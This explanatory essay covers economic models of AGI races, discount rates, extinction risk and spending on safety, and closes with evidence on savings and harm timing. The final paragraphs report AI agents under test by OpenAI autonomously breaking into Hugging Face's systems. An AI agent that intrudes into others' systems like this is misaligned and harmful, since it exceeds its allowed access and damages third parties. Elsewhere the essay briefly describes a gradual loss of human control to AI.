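*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a stronger conclusion with a simpler comparison. Two developers are close to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first or let the other do so. Write B for the value of a safe AGI, q for the chance of catastrophe, D for each developer's loss from one, and I for the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

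leading: (1 − q)B − qD − I

following: −qD

The term qD appears in both, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − q)B is greater than I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose B is $1 trillion, q is 50%, D is $10 trillion and I is $100 billion. The leader expects to lose $4.6 trillion and the follower $5 trillion. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but each still expects to do $400 billion better by leading than by following. If D doubles, the losses become $9.6 trillion and $10 trillion, and the difference is still $400 billion.

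In this example, a developer gains by going first once a safe AGI is worth more than $200 billion. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if a safe AGI is worth more than $10.2 trillion. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens this region because it raises the upper threshold but not the lower one.

A delay that applies to both developers cancels in the same way. If the harm comes ten years later and both discount at 10% a year, D counts as $3.9 trillion. The leader expects to lose $1.55 trillion and the follower $1.95 trillion, so leading is again better by $400 billion. The delay reduces both expected losses without changing what either developer does, so the result holds at any discount rate.

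The loss from a catastrophe cancels out only if each developer believes that holding back won't prevent it. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The loss from a war then counts only against attacking, so a larger loss deters more, and a more distant one would deter less. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model allows for mutual restraint before a race begins, but they suggest in their RAND report that incentives will continue to favor faster development.

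### Where the cancellation fails

A developer deciding how safe to make its own AI, however, compares two versions of its system that have different chances of causing a catastrophe, so D doesn't cancel.

Suppose the leader in the example could reduce q from 50% to 40% through safety work. On the paper's payoffs, this would be worth a tenth of B plus a tenth of D, or $1.1 trillion if the harm were immediate. With a ten-year delay and a 10% discount rate, it would be worth only $490 billion. If the safety work cost $800 billion, including the lower chance of arriving first, the leader would do it if the harm were immediate but skip it if the harm were delayed. Delay can therefore reduce the amount of safety the racers choose without changing their decision to race.

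The paper models differences in safety between developers only as fixed beliefs. A developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, worth D multiplied by the difference in risk. If it puts its own chance of catastrophe at 40% and its rival's at 50%, this reason is worth $1 trillion when harm is immediate and $390 billion after the ten-year delay. Discounting weakens this reason to race because the developer cares less about the later disaster it hopes to prevent. The paper leaves the question of how much developers choose to spend on safety to companion work.

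Danger can also discourage deployment when each firm has to pay for harm from its own product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI now or test it first and release it later. A firm whose AI causes a catastrophe is liable for part of the damage. An early release earns a larger market share, which can make firms release too soon. But if the AI is likely enough to be unsafe, neither firm releases it in the first period, because a firm that waits avoids liability for its own product.

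Impatience would probably discourage early release in this model. Choi and colleagues assume that releasing in the first period has a negative expected payoff in that period, and that the reward for gaining market share comes in the second. A firm that gave less weight to the second period would therefore have less reason to rush, much as present bias reduced research spending in *Chasing Contests*.

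### Races without dates

Some models produce reckless races even though time plays no part in them. In Polborn's model, a single developer would win the prize however tightly it restricted its technology, so it would have no reason to accept any danger. In the earlier example with two equal developers and an α of 3, the chance of catastrophe was about 7%. Raising α to 30, which makes a technical edge far more decisive, increases that chance to 42%, even though the developers are no less patient and the prize and the loss are unchanged.

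Polborn uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb during a war with Germany, as a historical case. Some of its scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all life on Earth. The harm would have been immediate, so no one could have discounted it as a distant problem. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped if the calculated chance had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work continued. Polborn suggests that a more realistic estimate, allowing for errors in the physicists' models, might have been 1%.

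*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that the way firms divide their resources between speed and safety is another cause of danger. When the same total is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, and the danger rises. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports that one firm can make the others slow down by convincingly committing to a slower, safer approach.

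Gan is less hopeful about what one firm can do. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of computing power they use for capability, but only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it falls to 6% if all three slow down.

The models also differ on whether more rivals make a race worse. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. As the number of labs grows, each accounts for a smaller part of the industry's hazard, so it has less reason to slow down. In Polborn's model, extra rivals can make the safest equilibrium safer, partly because a developer that becomes the most reckless faces the full increase in danger no matter how many rivals it has.

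Gan's result depends partly on how the danger divides among the labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest is largest with three labs and falls as more join. Each lab may then slow down as the industry grows, but in Gan's calculations for up to five labs, the total danger still rises because more labs could cause a catastrophe.

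## The view that patience matters only when danger grows over time

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, patient and impatient developers make the same choice, because discounting shrinks a developer's gains and losses by the same proportion. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that this can also happen in a race that unfolds over time, if the danger stays constant. When the danger grows as the race goes on, patient firms are more likely to hold back, because the danger is greatest in later years, to which impatient firms give little weight.

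### A race against a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. Since g is less than 1, the capability of a firm at full speed grows faster than the threshold.

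There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard rate is positive and either stays the same or rises as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger comes from having an overly capable system, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until safety catches up.

Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A_i and a rival with capability A_j earns profits at the rate

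exp(αA_i − βA_j)

Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Development costs nothing, and because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh study two plans. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, two firms at the threshold rise with it at speed g and face no danger. A firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile. Pacing doesn't always keep the firms safe. If they begin far above the threshold, they race under this plan too, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed in the meantime.

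### The effective hazard

To compare the plans, Fudenberg and Koh summarize the changing danger of a race in one number. The effective hazard is the constant hazard rate that would make a race worth exactly as much to the firms as the real one, starting from the threshold. If R is the value of racing for each dollar of current profit and r is the discount rate, then

effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

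The outcome depends on where this number falls:

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The cutoffs measure the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms slow from full speed to g, the growth rate of each one's profits falls by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, its growth rate falls by (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. So a moderate danger can justify slowing down together without justifying slowing down alone. In that middle range, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, since they will race if they expect a race but can sustain restraint if they expect it.

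These results apply to firms that respond only to current positions and ignore how each firm behaved in the past.

### Why the discount rate matters only if the hazard rises

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. For each dollar of current profit, racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) and pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is better when λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β). The discount rate r appears once in each denominator, so it cancels here, and it cancels from the upper cutoff in the same way.

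If the hazard rises with distance, the effective hazard becomes an average of the hazards at every date in the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that each date is weighted by its share of the expected, discounted profits from racing. A higher discount rate moves weight toward the early years, when the firms are still close to the threshold and fairly safe. This lowers the effective hazard but leaves the cutoffs unchanged. The effective hazard falls even though the future dangers are the same, because impatient firms put less value on the profits that those dangers threaten.

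Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, in which the hazard is 6.4124 times the distance above the threshold. At a discount rate of 3, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The unit of time is arbitrary, so a discount rate of 3 can be reasonable. If one unit is 20 years, the rate is 15% a year. Profits then grow by 5% a year in a joint race and 2.5% a year under pacing. The chance that a race has caused a disaster is about 9% after five years, 33% after ten and 80% after twenty.

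The table below changes only the discount rate in this case. It shows the value of three courses of action to a firm that has reached the threshold two years ahead of its rival, as multiples of the firm's current yearly profit. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the effective hazard and the first two values in the 15% row. The other figures are original calculations from their formulas.

| Discount rate per year (model's units) | Effective hazard (model's units) | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, then both race | Leader slows, then both pace | Equilibria |
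|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10% (2) | 1.12 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 12.2 | Pacing only |
| 15% (3) | 0.90 | 6.9 | 6.8 | 7.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 40% (8) | 0.41 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Racing only |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, the leader gains by slowing until its rival catches up, even if the rival keeps racing. At 15%, it gains by slowing only if the rival slows too. At 40%, the leader prefers to race even if its rival would have slowed. The leader's preference changes at rates of about 12.5% and 32%.

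The change occurs because a higher discount rate puts more weight on the early years, when the hazard is lower. At a discount rate of 10%, the average dollar of value in a race arrives seven years after the start, when the hazard is 5.6% a year. At a rate of 40%, it arrives after two and a half years, when the hazard is about 2% a year.

If the unit of time is shortened to two years, profits grow by 50% a year in a joint race, the chance of disaster reaches one half after 16 months instead of 13 years, and the three discount rates in the table become 100%, 150% and 400% a year. Few companies are that impatient, so in this model ordinary differences in patience decide the outcome only in a fairly slow race. Fudenberg and Koh also require the discount rate to be higher than the growth rate of profits in a joint race, so their model does not cover a 10% discount rate with 50% growth.

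Patience also matters when firms can reward or punish past behavior. In the racing-only range, Fudenberg and Koh prove that no such arrangement can prevent a race between firms that start level at the threshold, but the proof holds only if the discount rate plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β). In the worked case this limit is 5, and the sum in the 40% row is well above it. They also find that, under a constant hazard in the middle range, very patient firms can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Patience helps them cooperate in this way, but taking turns is more dangerous than pacing.

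### When a firm judges one step at a time

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different result in *Racing to Ruin*, where the discount rate does not affect a firm's basic decision even though the danger can grow. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can restart. The danger comes from developing more capable AI, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits with no further risk.

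Take a firm whose rival has already stopped. It currently earns $1 billion a year, and one more month of development would raise its profits by 2% for good, with a 1.5% chance of a disaster that ends them. At a discount rate of 10%, its future profits are worth $10 billion, so the month brings an expected gain of $200 million and an expected loss of $150 million. At 3%, its future profits are worth about $33 billion, and the gain and loss become $667 million and $500 million. The firm continues in both cases. In general, it goes on as long as

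proportional growth of its profits > hazard rate

The discount rate cancels out because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same stream of future profits. The firm can also stop after any step, so it doesn't need to weigh the greater dangers of later steps until it reaches them.

The same comparison limits how far both firms go. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm level with its rival would no longer gain by advancing alone. At least one goes as far as a firm would if its rival had stayed at the start. The discount rate doesn't change either limit, but it can affect where the firms stop between them.

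Rivalry, however, can change the upper limit substantially. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profits are its share of a market that grows with its own capability. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop when the chance that development has caused a disaster is about 22%. If a firm that is ahead gets a larger share, that chance can reach 78% under the settings the paper uses to illustrate moderate competition. Both figures follow from the paper's formulas and hold at any discount rate.

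Growing danger alone does not make patience matter. In *Racing to Ruin*, each step carries its own danger but adds none later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a step today leaves the firm further above the safety threshold for years, and if the hazard rises with distance, the step makes those years more dangerous. The discount rate matters there because part of the harm arrives after the gain has begun.

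### Adding a payment that comes at once

The result in *Racing to Ruin* breaks down if continuing to develop brings money that a disaster can't take back. Suppose that, on top of its ordinary profits π, a firm's owners receive an extra b per year for as long as it keeps developing, perhaps by selling shares to investors who are excited by its progress. The rule for continuing then becomes

growth of profits + r × b/π > hazard rate

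This extension is an original calculation. The extra term appears because the firm's future profits are worth π/r, so a higher r makes an immediate payment larger relative to them.

For example, suppose profits are $1 billion a year and growing by 20%, and the hazard rate is 25% a year. Without an extra payment, the firm stops at any discount rate. If b is also $1 billion, it adds 3 percentage points to the left side at a discount rate of 3%, for a total of 23%, and the firm still stops. For a less patient firm with a discount rate of 10% and the same hazard rate, the total is 30% and the firm continues.

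A moderate early payment that stays safe can make impatience dangerous under a constant hazard, even if it is only part of the prize. In this example, any discount rate above 5% is enough to keep the firm going.

### When rivals are slow to notice

Patience also matters under a constant hazard if firms can't see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops may have to wait for its rival to notice and stop too. Until then, it loses ground and is still exposed to a disaster. An impatient firm gives less weight to the eventual benefit of both firms stopping, so it needs its rival to respond sooner.

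Fudenberg and Koh derive an exact condition for the case in which the hazard λ is constant and profits have the same form as before. Stopping first beats racing forever only if the rival notices, on average, in less than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

The longest delay that firms can tolerate is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so doubling the rate halves the limit. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the limit is 15 units of time at a discount rate of 0.1 and 7.5 at a rate of 0.2. When the average delay is longer than the limit, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes.

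The same thing happens in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when firms develop systems privately and release them after a lag. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead before its rival can respond, so its profits rise first and fall later, when the rival retaliates. Longer lags therefore make restraint harder to sustain.

The lag that firms can tolerate depends on their patience. Suppose the hazard in the worked case, with its unit of 20 years, were a constant 2.75% a year instead of rising, which is slightly above the lower cutoff of 2.5%. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, firms could then sustain pacing with a lag of up to 17 months if they discounted at 10% a year, 10 months at 15%, and just over 3 months at 40%. With no lag, the discount rate would not affect whether pacing is possible.

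This weakens the claim that patience matters only when danger grows, since AI companies often keep new systems private for months. It also points to a remedy that doesn't require anyone to be more patient. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could reveal internal progress before release, which would shorten or remove the lag.

### When the prize is far away

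In all of these examples, impatience either makes no difference or encourages racing. But impatience can slow a race down when firms pay for research now and receive the prize only after a discovery, as in older models of patent races. Present bias also slowed the race in *Chasing Contests*.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analyzes n firms that each make a single payment for research at the start. A larger payment, x, gives a firm a higher chance per unit of time, h, of making the discovery. The first to discover it earns v a year forever, which is worth v/r at the moment of discovery, and the others get nothing. If the other firms' combined chance per unit of time is a, one firm's expected payoff is

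(v/r) × h/(a + h + r) − x

A higher discount rate reduces this payoff by lowering the value of the profits that follow the discovery and of a prize that the firm has to wait for. Both effects reduce what an equally matched firm gains from spending a little more on research, so impatient firms race less intensely.

The second effect is less reliable than it looks. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assume that firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds, apart from a fixed cost F at the start. If W is the value of the prize at the moment of discovery, the expected payoff is

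(W × h − x)/(a + h + r) − F

where x is now spending per unit of time. If W stays fixed, a higher discount rate makes firms spend faster. A firm that wins today gains the prize but gives up its chance of winning later. Impatience makes that later chance less valuable, so the firm will pay more to win now. If the prize is instead a stream of yearly profits, W equals v/r and falls as r rises. This effect is stronger, and firms spend less.

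The following original calculation shows the size of these effects for two equal firms when the discount rate doubles from 5% to 10% a year. It leaves out the fixed cost and assumes that doubling a firm's yearly chance of discovery quadruples the cost. The two right-hand columns differ in how soon the firms expect the first discovery at the 5% rate.

| Model and prize | Change in research spending, discovery expected in 2 years | Change in research spending, discovery expected in 10 years |
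|---|---:|---:|
| Loury, prize of fixed value when won | −2% | −19% |
| Loury, yearly profits forever | −52% | −66% |
| Lee and Wilde, prize of fixed value when won | +8% | +13% |
| Lee and Wilde, yearly profits forever | −70% | −68% |

In the first row, an impatient firm hardly changes its plans for a prize two years away but cuts its spending by almost a fifth for one ten years away. The larger cuts occur mainly because the profits would last for decades after the discovery, and doubling the discount rate halves their value.

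The contrast with the AI models comes partly from the cost of research. Fudenberg and Koh let firms develop at full speed for free. Gan's labs hurry because they are impatient to collect their payoff, and they divide up computing power they already have. If *Cooperating against Catastrophe* included the cost of research, a higher discount rate would still make firms care less about later danger, but it would also make racing less attractive. Which effect was larger would depend on how much of the spending came up front.

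The patent models also leave out much of what makes AI development a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), which Fudenberg wrote with Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, points out that in the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, a firm's past research has no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm can ever pull ahead. AI companies do build on their earlier work, and a company that cuts its spending may fall behind for good. That fear could keep an impatient company racing even when the prize is distant.

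Lower research spending would delay dangerous systems and give outside safety research more time, but it would not necessarily make a company more careful. The impatience that leads a company to spend less on capability could also lead it to cut its safety budget.

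## The view that danger itself makes people impatient

The models described so far take the discount rate as given and calculate how much danger developers will accept. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that danger also affects the discount rate. People who expect human extinction become less patient, because they may not be around to enjoy later benefits. Preventing extinction is an investment in the future, so the people who take the danger most seriously could have the least reason to invest in prevention.

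### Why children offset one risk and not the other

In Growiec and Prettner's model, humanity faces an extinction risk M in each period, taken here to be a year. If humanity survives, each person faces a separate risk m of dying. The model leaves out every other reason for discounting. A person who cares only about their own life gives a benefit one year away the discount factor

(1 − M)(1 − m)

The risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else have the same effect here, because a selfish person loses as much either way.

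The result changes if people care about their descendants. With a birth rate of b, the discount factor for a whole family line is (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). If births replace deaths, the last two factors cancel and leave 1 − M. A parent who dies before a benefit arrives can expect a child to enjoy it, but extinction kills them both. A planner who adds up everyone's welfare reaches the same discount factor in the long run.

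Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version, in which people value descendants according to the genes they share. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births offset only part of the risk of death.

The following table, an original illustration, shows how much of its full weight a benefit keeps when it is 30 years away, the yearly risk of death is 2% and births replace deaths. The middle row assumes that births offset half of the death risk.

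| Whose welfare counts | No extinction risk | Extinction risk of 1% a year | Extinction risk of 5% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only one's own | 55% | 40% | 12% |
| Descendants, by shared genes | 74% | 55% | 16% |
| Descendants, equally with oneself | 100% | 74% | 21% |

An extinction risk of 5% a year removes 79% of the weight in every row, however much people care about their descendants.

The risk of extinction acts like a higher discount rate only when people don't know when extinction will come. Growiec and Prettner find that if people know the exact date, they discount only for their own risk of death until then and treat the date as a fixed horizon, after which nothing counts.

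In either case, people respond to the risk they believe in, which may be far from the true one. Growiec and Prettner think that politicians currently behave as if M were about zero, but worry that acknowledging the danger could increase it further, because greater impatience would reduce investment in prevention. They make an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the risk, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI. People may approve such a measure and expect a longer future as a result.

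### Danger created by rivals

Growiec and Prettner do not discuss competition, and none of the race models described above applies their idea. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes closest, but it cites their paper only to treat impatience as a separate channel from its own result, in which a shared catastrophe cancels out. The rest of this argument is therefore an inference.

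If a company's rivals are dangerous, the company may not survive long enough to benefit from its own caution. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year until a disaster occurs, discounts at 2% a year and creates a disaster risk of 1% a year. If nobody else creates any danger, its future profits are worth $33.3 billion. Halving its own risk would raise that to $40 billion, so it would pay up to $6.7 billion today for safety work that achieved this. Now suppose rivals add a risk of 7% a year. The company's future profits are worth only $10 billion, and the same safety work adds $0.53 billion. A $2 billion program to do that work would have been profitable before, but now it would cost more than it returns. If the company cancels it, the rivals face more danger too, and have less reason to be careful themselves.

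Health economists have studied a similar problem. Someone who is likely to die of malaria has less to gain from giving up cigarettes. Dow, Holmes and colleagues, in *Disease Complementarities and the Evaluation of Public Health Interventions*, argue that a program against one disease can encourage people to protect themselves against others, because they have more to gain from doing so when they are more likely to survive the first. By the same logic, a rule that made one AI company safer would give its competitors a longer future to protect.

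The inference does not hold in every race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, outside danger would cancel out of a firm's decision to continue, just as the discount rate did. Gan's hurdle has no term for outside danger either, because a likely catastrophe shrinks everything a lab hopes to receive by the same proportion.

Outside danger weakens the case for safety when a developer pays for safety at the start or collects the prize before the harm. In the two-developer example, with a loss 1.25 times the prize and a discount rate of 3%, the developers give up on safety once the harm comes more than 7.4 years after the prize. If other companies add a 5% yearly risk of a disaster that would end everything, the effective discount rate rises to 8% and the threshold falls to 2.8 years. The developers have less to fear from causing a disaster later because another company may cause one first.

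### How the incentive depends on what safety work can achieve

Greater danger shortens the future, but it also means that there is more danger to remove. A simple calculation shows which effect is larger. Take a benefit worth 1 a year for as long as humanity survives, and let p be the rate at which people discount for reasons other than extinction. The whole stream is then worth

1/(M + p)

When p is 2%, the stream is worth about 33 years of the benefit if M is 1% a year and about 8 years if M is 10%.

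Removing a small amount of risk, x, adds about x/(M + p)² to this value. This case fits the paradox, since the gain is 16 times smaller when M is 10% than when it is 1%, because M + p is four times larger and the formula squares it.

Safety work might instead remove a fixed fraction f of the risk. If f is small, the gain is about fM/(M + p)², which rises until M equals p and then falls. With p at 2%, greater danger strengthens the incentive to do safety work as long as the extinction risk is below 2% a year. Removing the entire risk is always worth more when the danger is greater.

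The next table gives exact gains for three kinds of safety work, in years of the benefit, with p at 2%.

| Yearly extinction risk | Removing 0.1 percentage points | Removing a tenth of the risk | Removing all of the risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 17 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 25 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 0.8 | 42 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 45 |

A company that fixes one of many dangerous systems is probably in the first situation, since the other systems remain just as dangerous. A better method of controlling AI, if every developer adopted it, might remove a fraction f of the total risk. The turning point is then p/√(1 − f), which is higher for larger f. If safety work could remove 90% of the risk, more danger would strengthen the incentive up to an M of 6.3% a year.

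Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is close to the case in the last column, because it removes all danger for firms at the safety threshold. In both, a higher hazard strengthens the case for restraint.

The turning point also depends on p. Growiec and Prettner's model has no discounting for reasons other than extinction, so p is zero. Any increase in danger then reduces the value of removing a fixed fraction of it, unless that fraction is 100%. But they cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted at an average of about 33% a year, and note that models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even if only part of these rates comes from causes other than extinction, the turning point could be well above 2%. Impatient people would pay less for safety at any given level of danger, but the amount they would pay would keep rising over a wider range of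 danger.

These figures assume that people pay for safety in a single payment at the start. If they pay every year instead, extinction also ends the payments, and the paradox becomes weaker. To remove a tenth of the risk, people would give up 3.3% of the yearly benefit at an M of 1%, and 8.3% at an M of 10%. The share they would give up to remove a fixed fraction of the risk rises with M at every level of danger. The share they would give up to remove a small fixed amount of risk still falls, but by a factor of 4 between 1% and 10%, instead of 16.

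*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, similarly measures the value of safety by how much consumption a planner would sacrifice to avoid extinction risk. Even when the risk grows over time but stays below a very low ceiling, a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption. A more impatient planner would give up less, because the most dangerous years are far away.

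The calculation also gives less reason to worry that acknowledging danger will backfire. People who think the risk is zero see no benefit in safety work. Convincing them that the risk is 1% a year would make them less patient, but it would also give them a reason to act. The paradox is a more serious problem for people who already believe that the danger is high and that nothing within their means would reduce it by much.

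### Evidence from savings, a prophecy and interest rates

Most of the direct evidence concerns saving, and much of it comes from the Cold War. Slemrod (1982), in *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, found that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war was greater, though he did not regard his tests as conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compares 20 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a 4.1-percentage-point fall in the net private saving rate. An effect that large is doubtful, since the countries differ in many ways that affect both saving and fear.

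Evidence on individuals avoids some of this problem. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. They also cite a Gallup poll from the end of 1983 in which 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. A 50% chance over ten years is a hazard rate of about 7% a year, which would give anyone who expected to die in the war a strong reason to spend money now.

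A religious prophecy provided a sharper test. The American radio host Harold Camping predicted that the end of the world would begin on May 21, 2011. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in the weeks before that date, in which 23 of his followers were offered $5 immediately or a larger payment after it. All but one preferred the $5 to any later payment below $500. The comparison group was 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a day of judgment but do not claim to know when it will come. Half were willing to wait for $7 or less. The choices were private and involved real money, so the followers were probably not just trying to impress each other.

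The experiment shows that people can act on a belief in imminent doom, at least when they are almost certain of it and expect it on a specific date. It provides little evidence about prevention, because Camping's followers did not think anyone could stop the event.

Financial markets might show whether investors expect an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that nobody will be alive to collect a debt in a year needs about 5.3% in extra interest to make the loan. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a 2023 forum post that expecting AI to cause extinction should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Expecting AI to make everyone rich should raise them too, because people would have less reason to save. Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either advanced AI was probably a long way off or investors were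 badly underestimating how soon it would come.

The argument from low interest rates rests on the assumption that people who expect extinction would save less, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Rates could equally be low because investors fear extinction but keep saving in case they survive.

High interest rates would also be hard to interpret. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect wealthier people to control more of the labor done by AI. Their competition for wealth raises interest rates substantially before the technology arrives, even though nobody in the model has become less patient. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the part of the argument about growth, on the grounds that economic growth is not a single thing.

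Some newer evidence about AI and saving concerns jobs. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) reports that US workers' fear of losing a job to AI grew sharply between December 2024 and December 2025 and affected how much households expected to save. Workers who expect to lose their income may save less simply because they expect to have less money.

Saving less for old age is also different from doing less to prevent a disaster, because retirement savings are useful only to someone who survives, while prevention makes survival more likely. Tangermann's *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* describes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who does not save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Soares has nevertheless made a career of trying to prevent that.

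## How long after the prize harm comes, and what not knowing the date does

Whether impatience makes developers careless depends on how long harm takes to arrive. The examples above assume a delay, usually of five or ten years, but forecasters disagree widely about the real figure. In some scenarios a catastrophe comes within months of the decisive advances, so ordinary discounting hardly matters. In others the damage builds up over decades. Nobody knows the date in advance, and a developer that can't rule out harm next year has a reason for caution that it would lack if it knew the harm was exactly ten years away.

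### Fast and slow scenarios

The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe in Gan's model come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes ways to regulate American AI companies. The group gives the numbers only as an example and is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. In Gan's formulas, the hazard rate starts at only about 0.5% a month. The final rate, Gan notes, would imply a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month if it stayed constant. If a catastrophe happens in this scenario, it is about as likely to come after month 16 as before it.

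Some of the prize arrives earlier than that, because investors pay for shares in AI companies long before takeoff ends. A founder who sold shares at the start of takeoff would typically have the money for about 16 months before a catastrophe. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a loss 16 months away keeps 88% of its weight. In the two-developer example, where the loss is a quarter larger than the prize, developers with this discount rate stay fully careful unless the harm is more than 2.2 years away, so a 16-month delay wouldn't change their choice. At a rate of 20%, the limit falls to 1.1 years, and they would no longer be fully careful.

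Takeoff could also last much longer. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for the same stretch of progress have medians of 9 to 18 months, but with a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and more than 15.5 years in the slowest.

A gradual loss of human influence would be slower still. Companies, governments and armies might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it makes them well, until people could no longer regain control. The catastrophe would have no single date, and the companies that sold the AI could earn profits throughout the decline.

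A forecast of mass deaths gives some idea of how long harm might take to come if AI progresses slowly. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. If progress is slow, the median expert puts this chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, so roughly half of the century's risk lies beyond 2050. For a company that collects its prize in 2026, a loss in 2050 counts 49% as much as the same loss in 2026 at a discount rate of 3%, and 9% as much at a rate of 10%. If progress is rapid, the experts' figure for 2030 rises to 1%.

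The view that delay makes developers careless is therefore much stronger for slow scenarios. In the 18-month scenario, the delay would matter much only to a developer who was very impatient or about to leave, and rivalry explains more of the carelessness than delay does.

### When harm happens, when people notice it and when the developer pays

In a disaster that kills everyone, the harm happens, people notice it and the developer suffers the loss at practically the same moment. With lesser harm, these events can be years apart. Suppose that a system does damage in year three, investigators trace it to the developer in year eight, and a court orders compensation in year twelve. At a discount rate of 10%, the developer counts the loss at 30% of its size, compared with 74% if it had to pay in year three. An executive who plans to leave after five years ignores the loss altogether, even though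 the damage happens before then.

These gaps appeared on a smaller scale in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to July 11. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose system it was.

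OpenAI took longer to recognize the attackers as its own agents. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on July 16 but didn't realize until July 20 that the break-in was part of an incident it was already investigating. It announced this on July 21, ten days after the attack.

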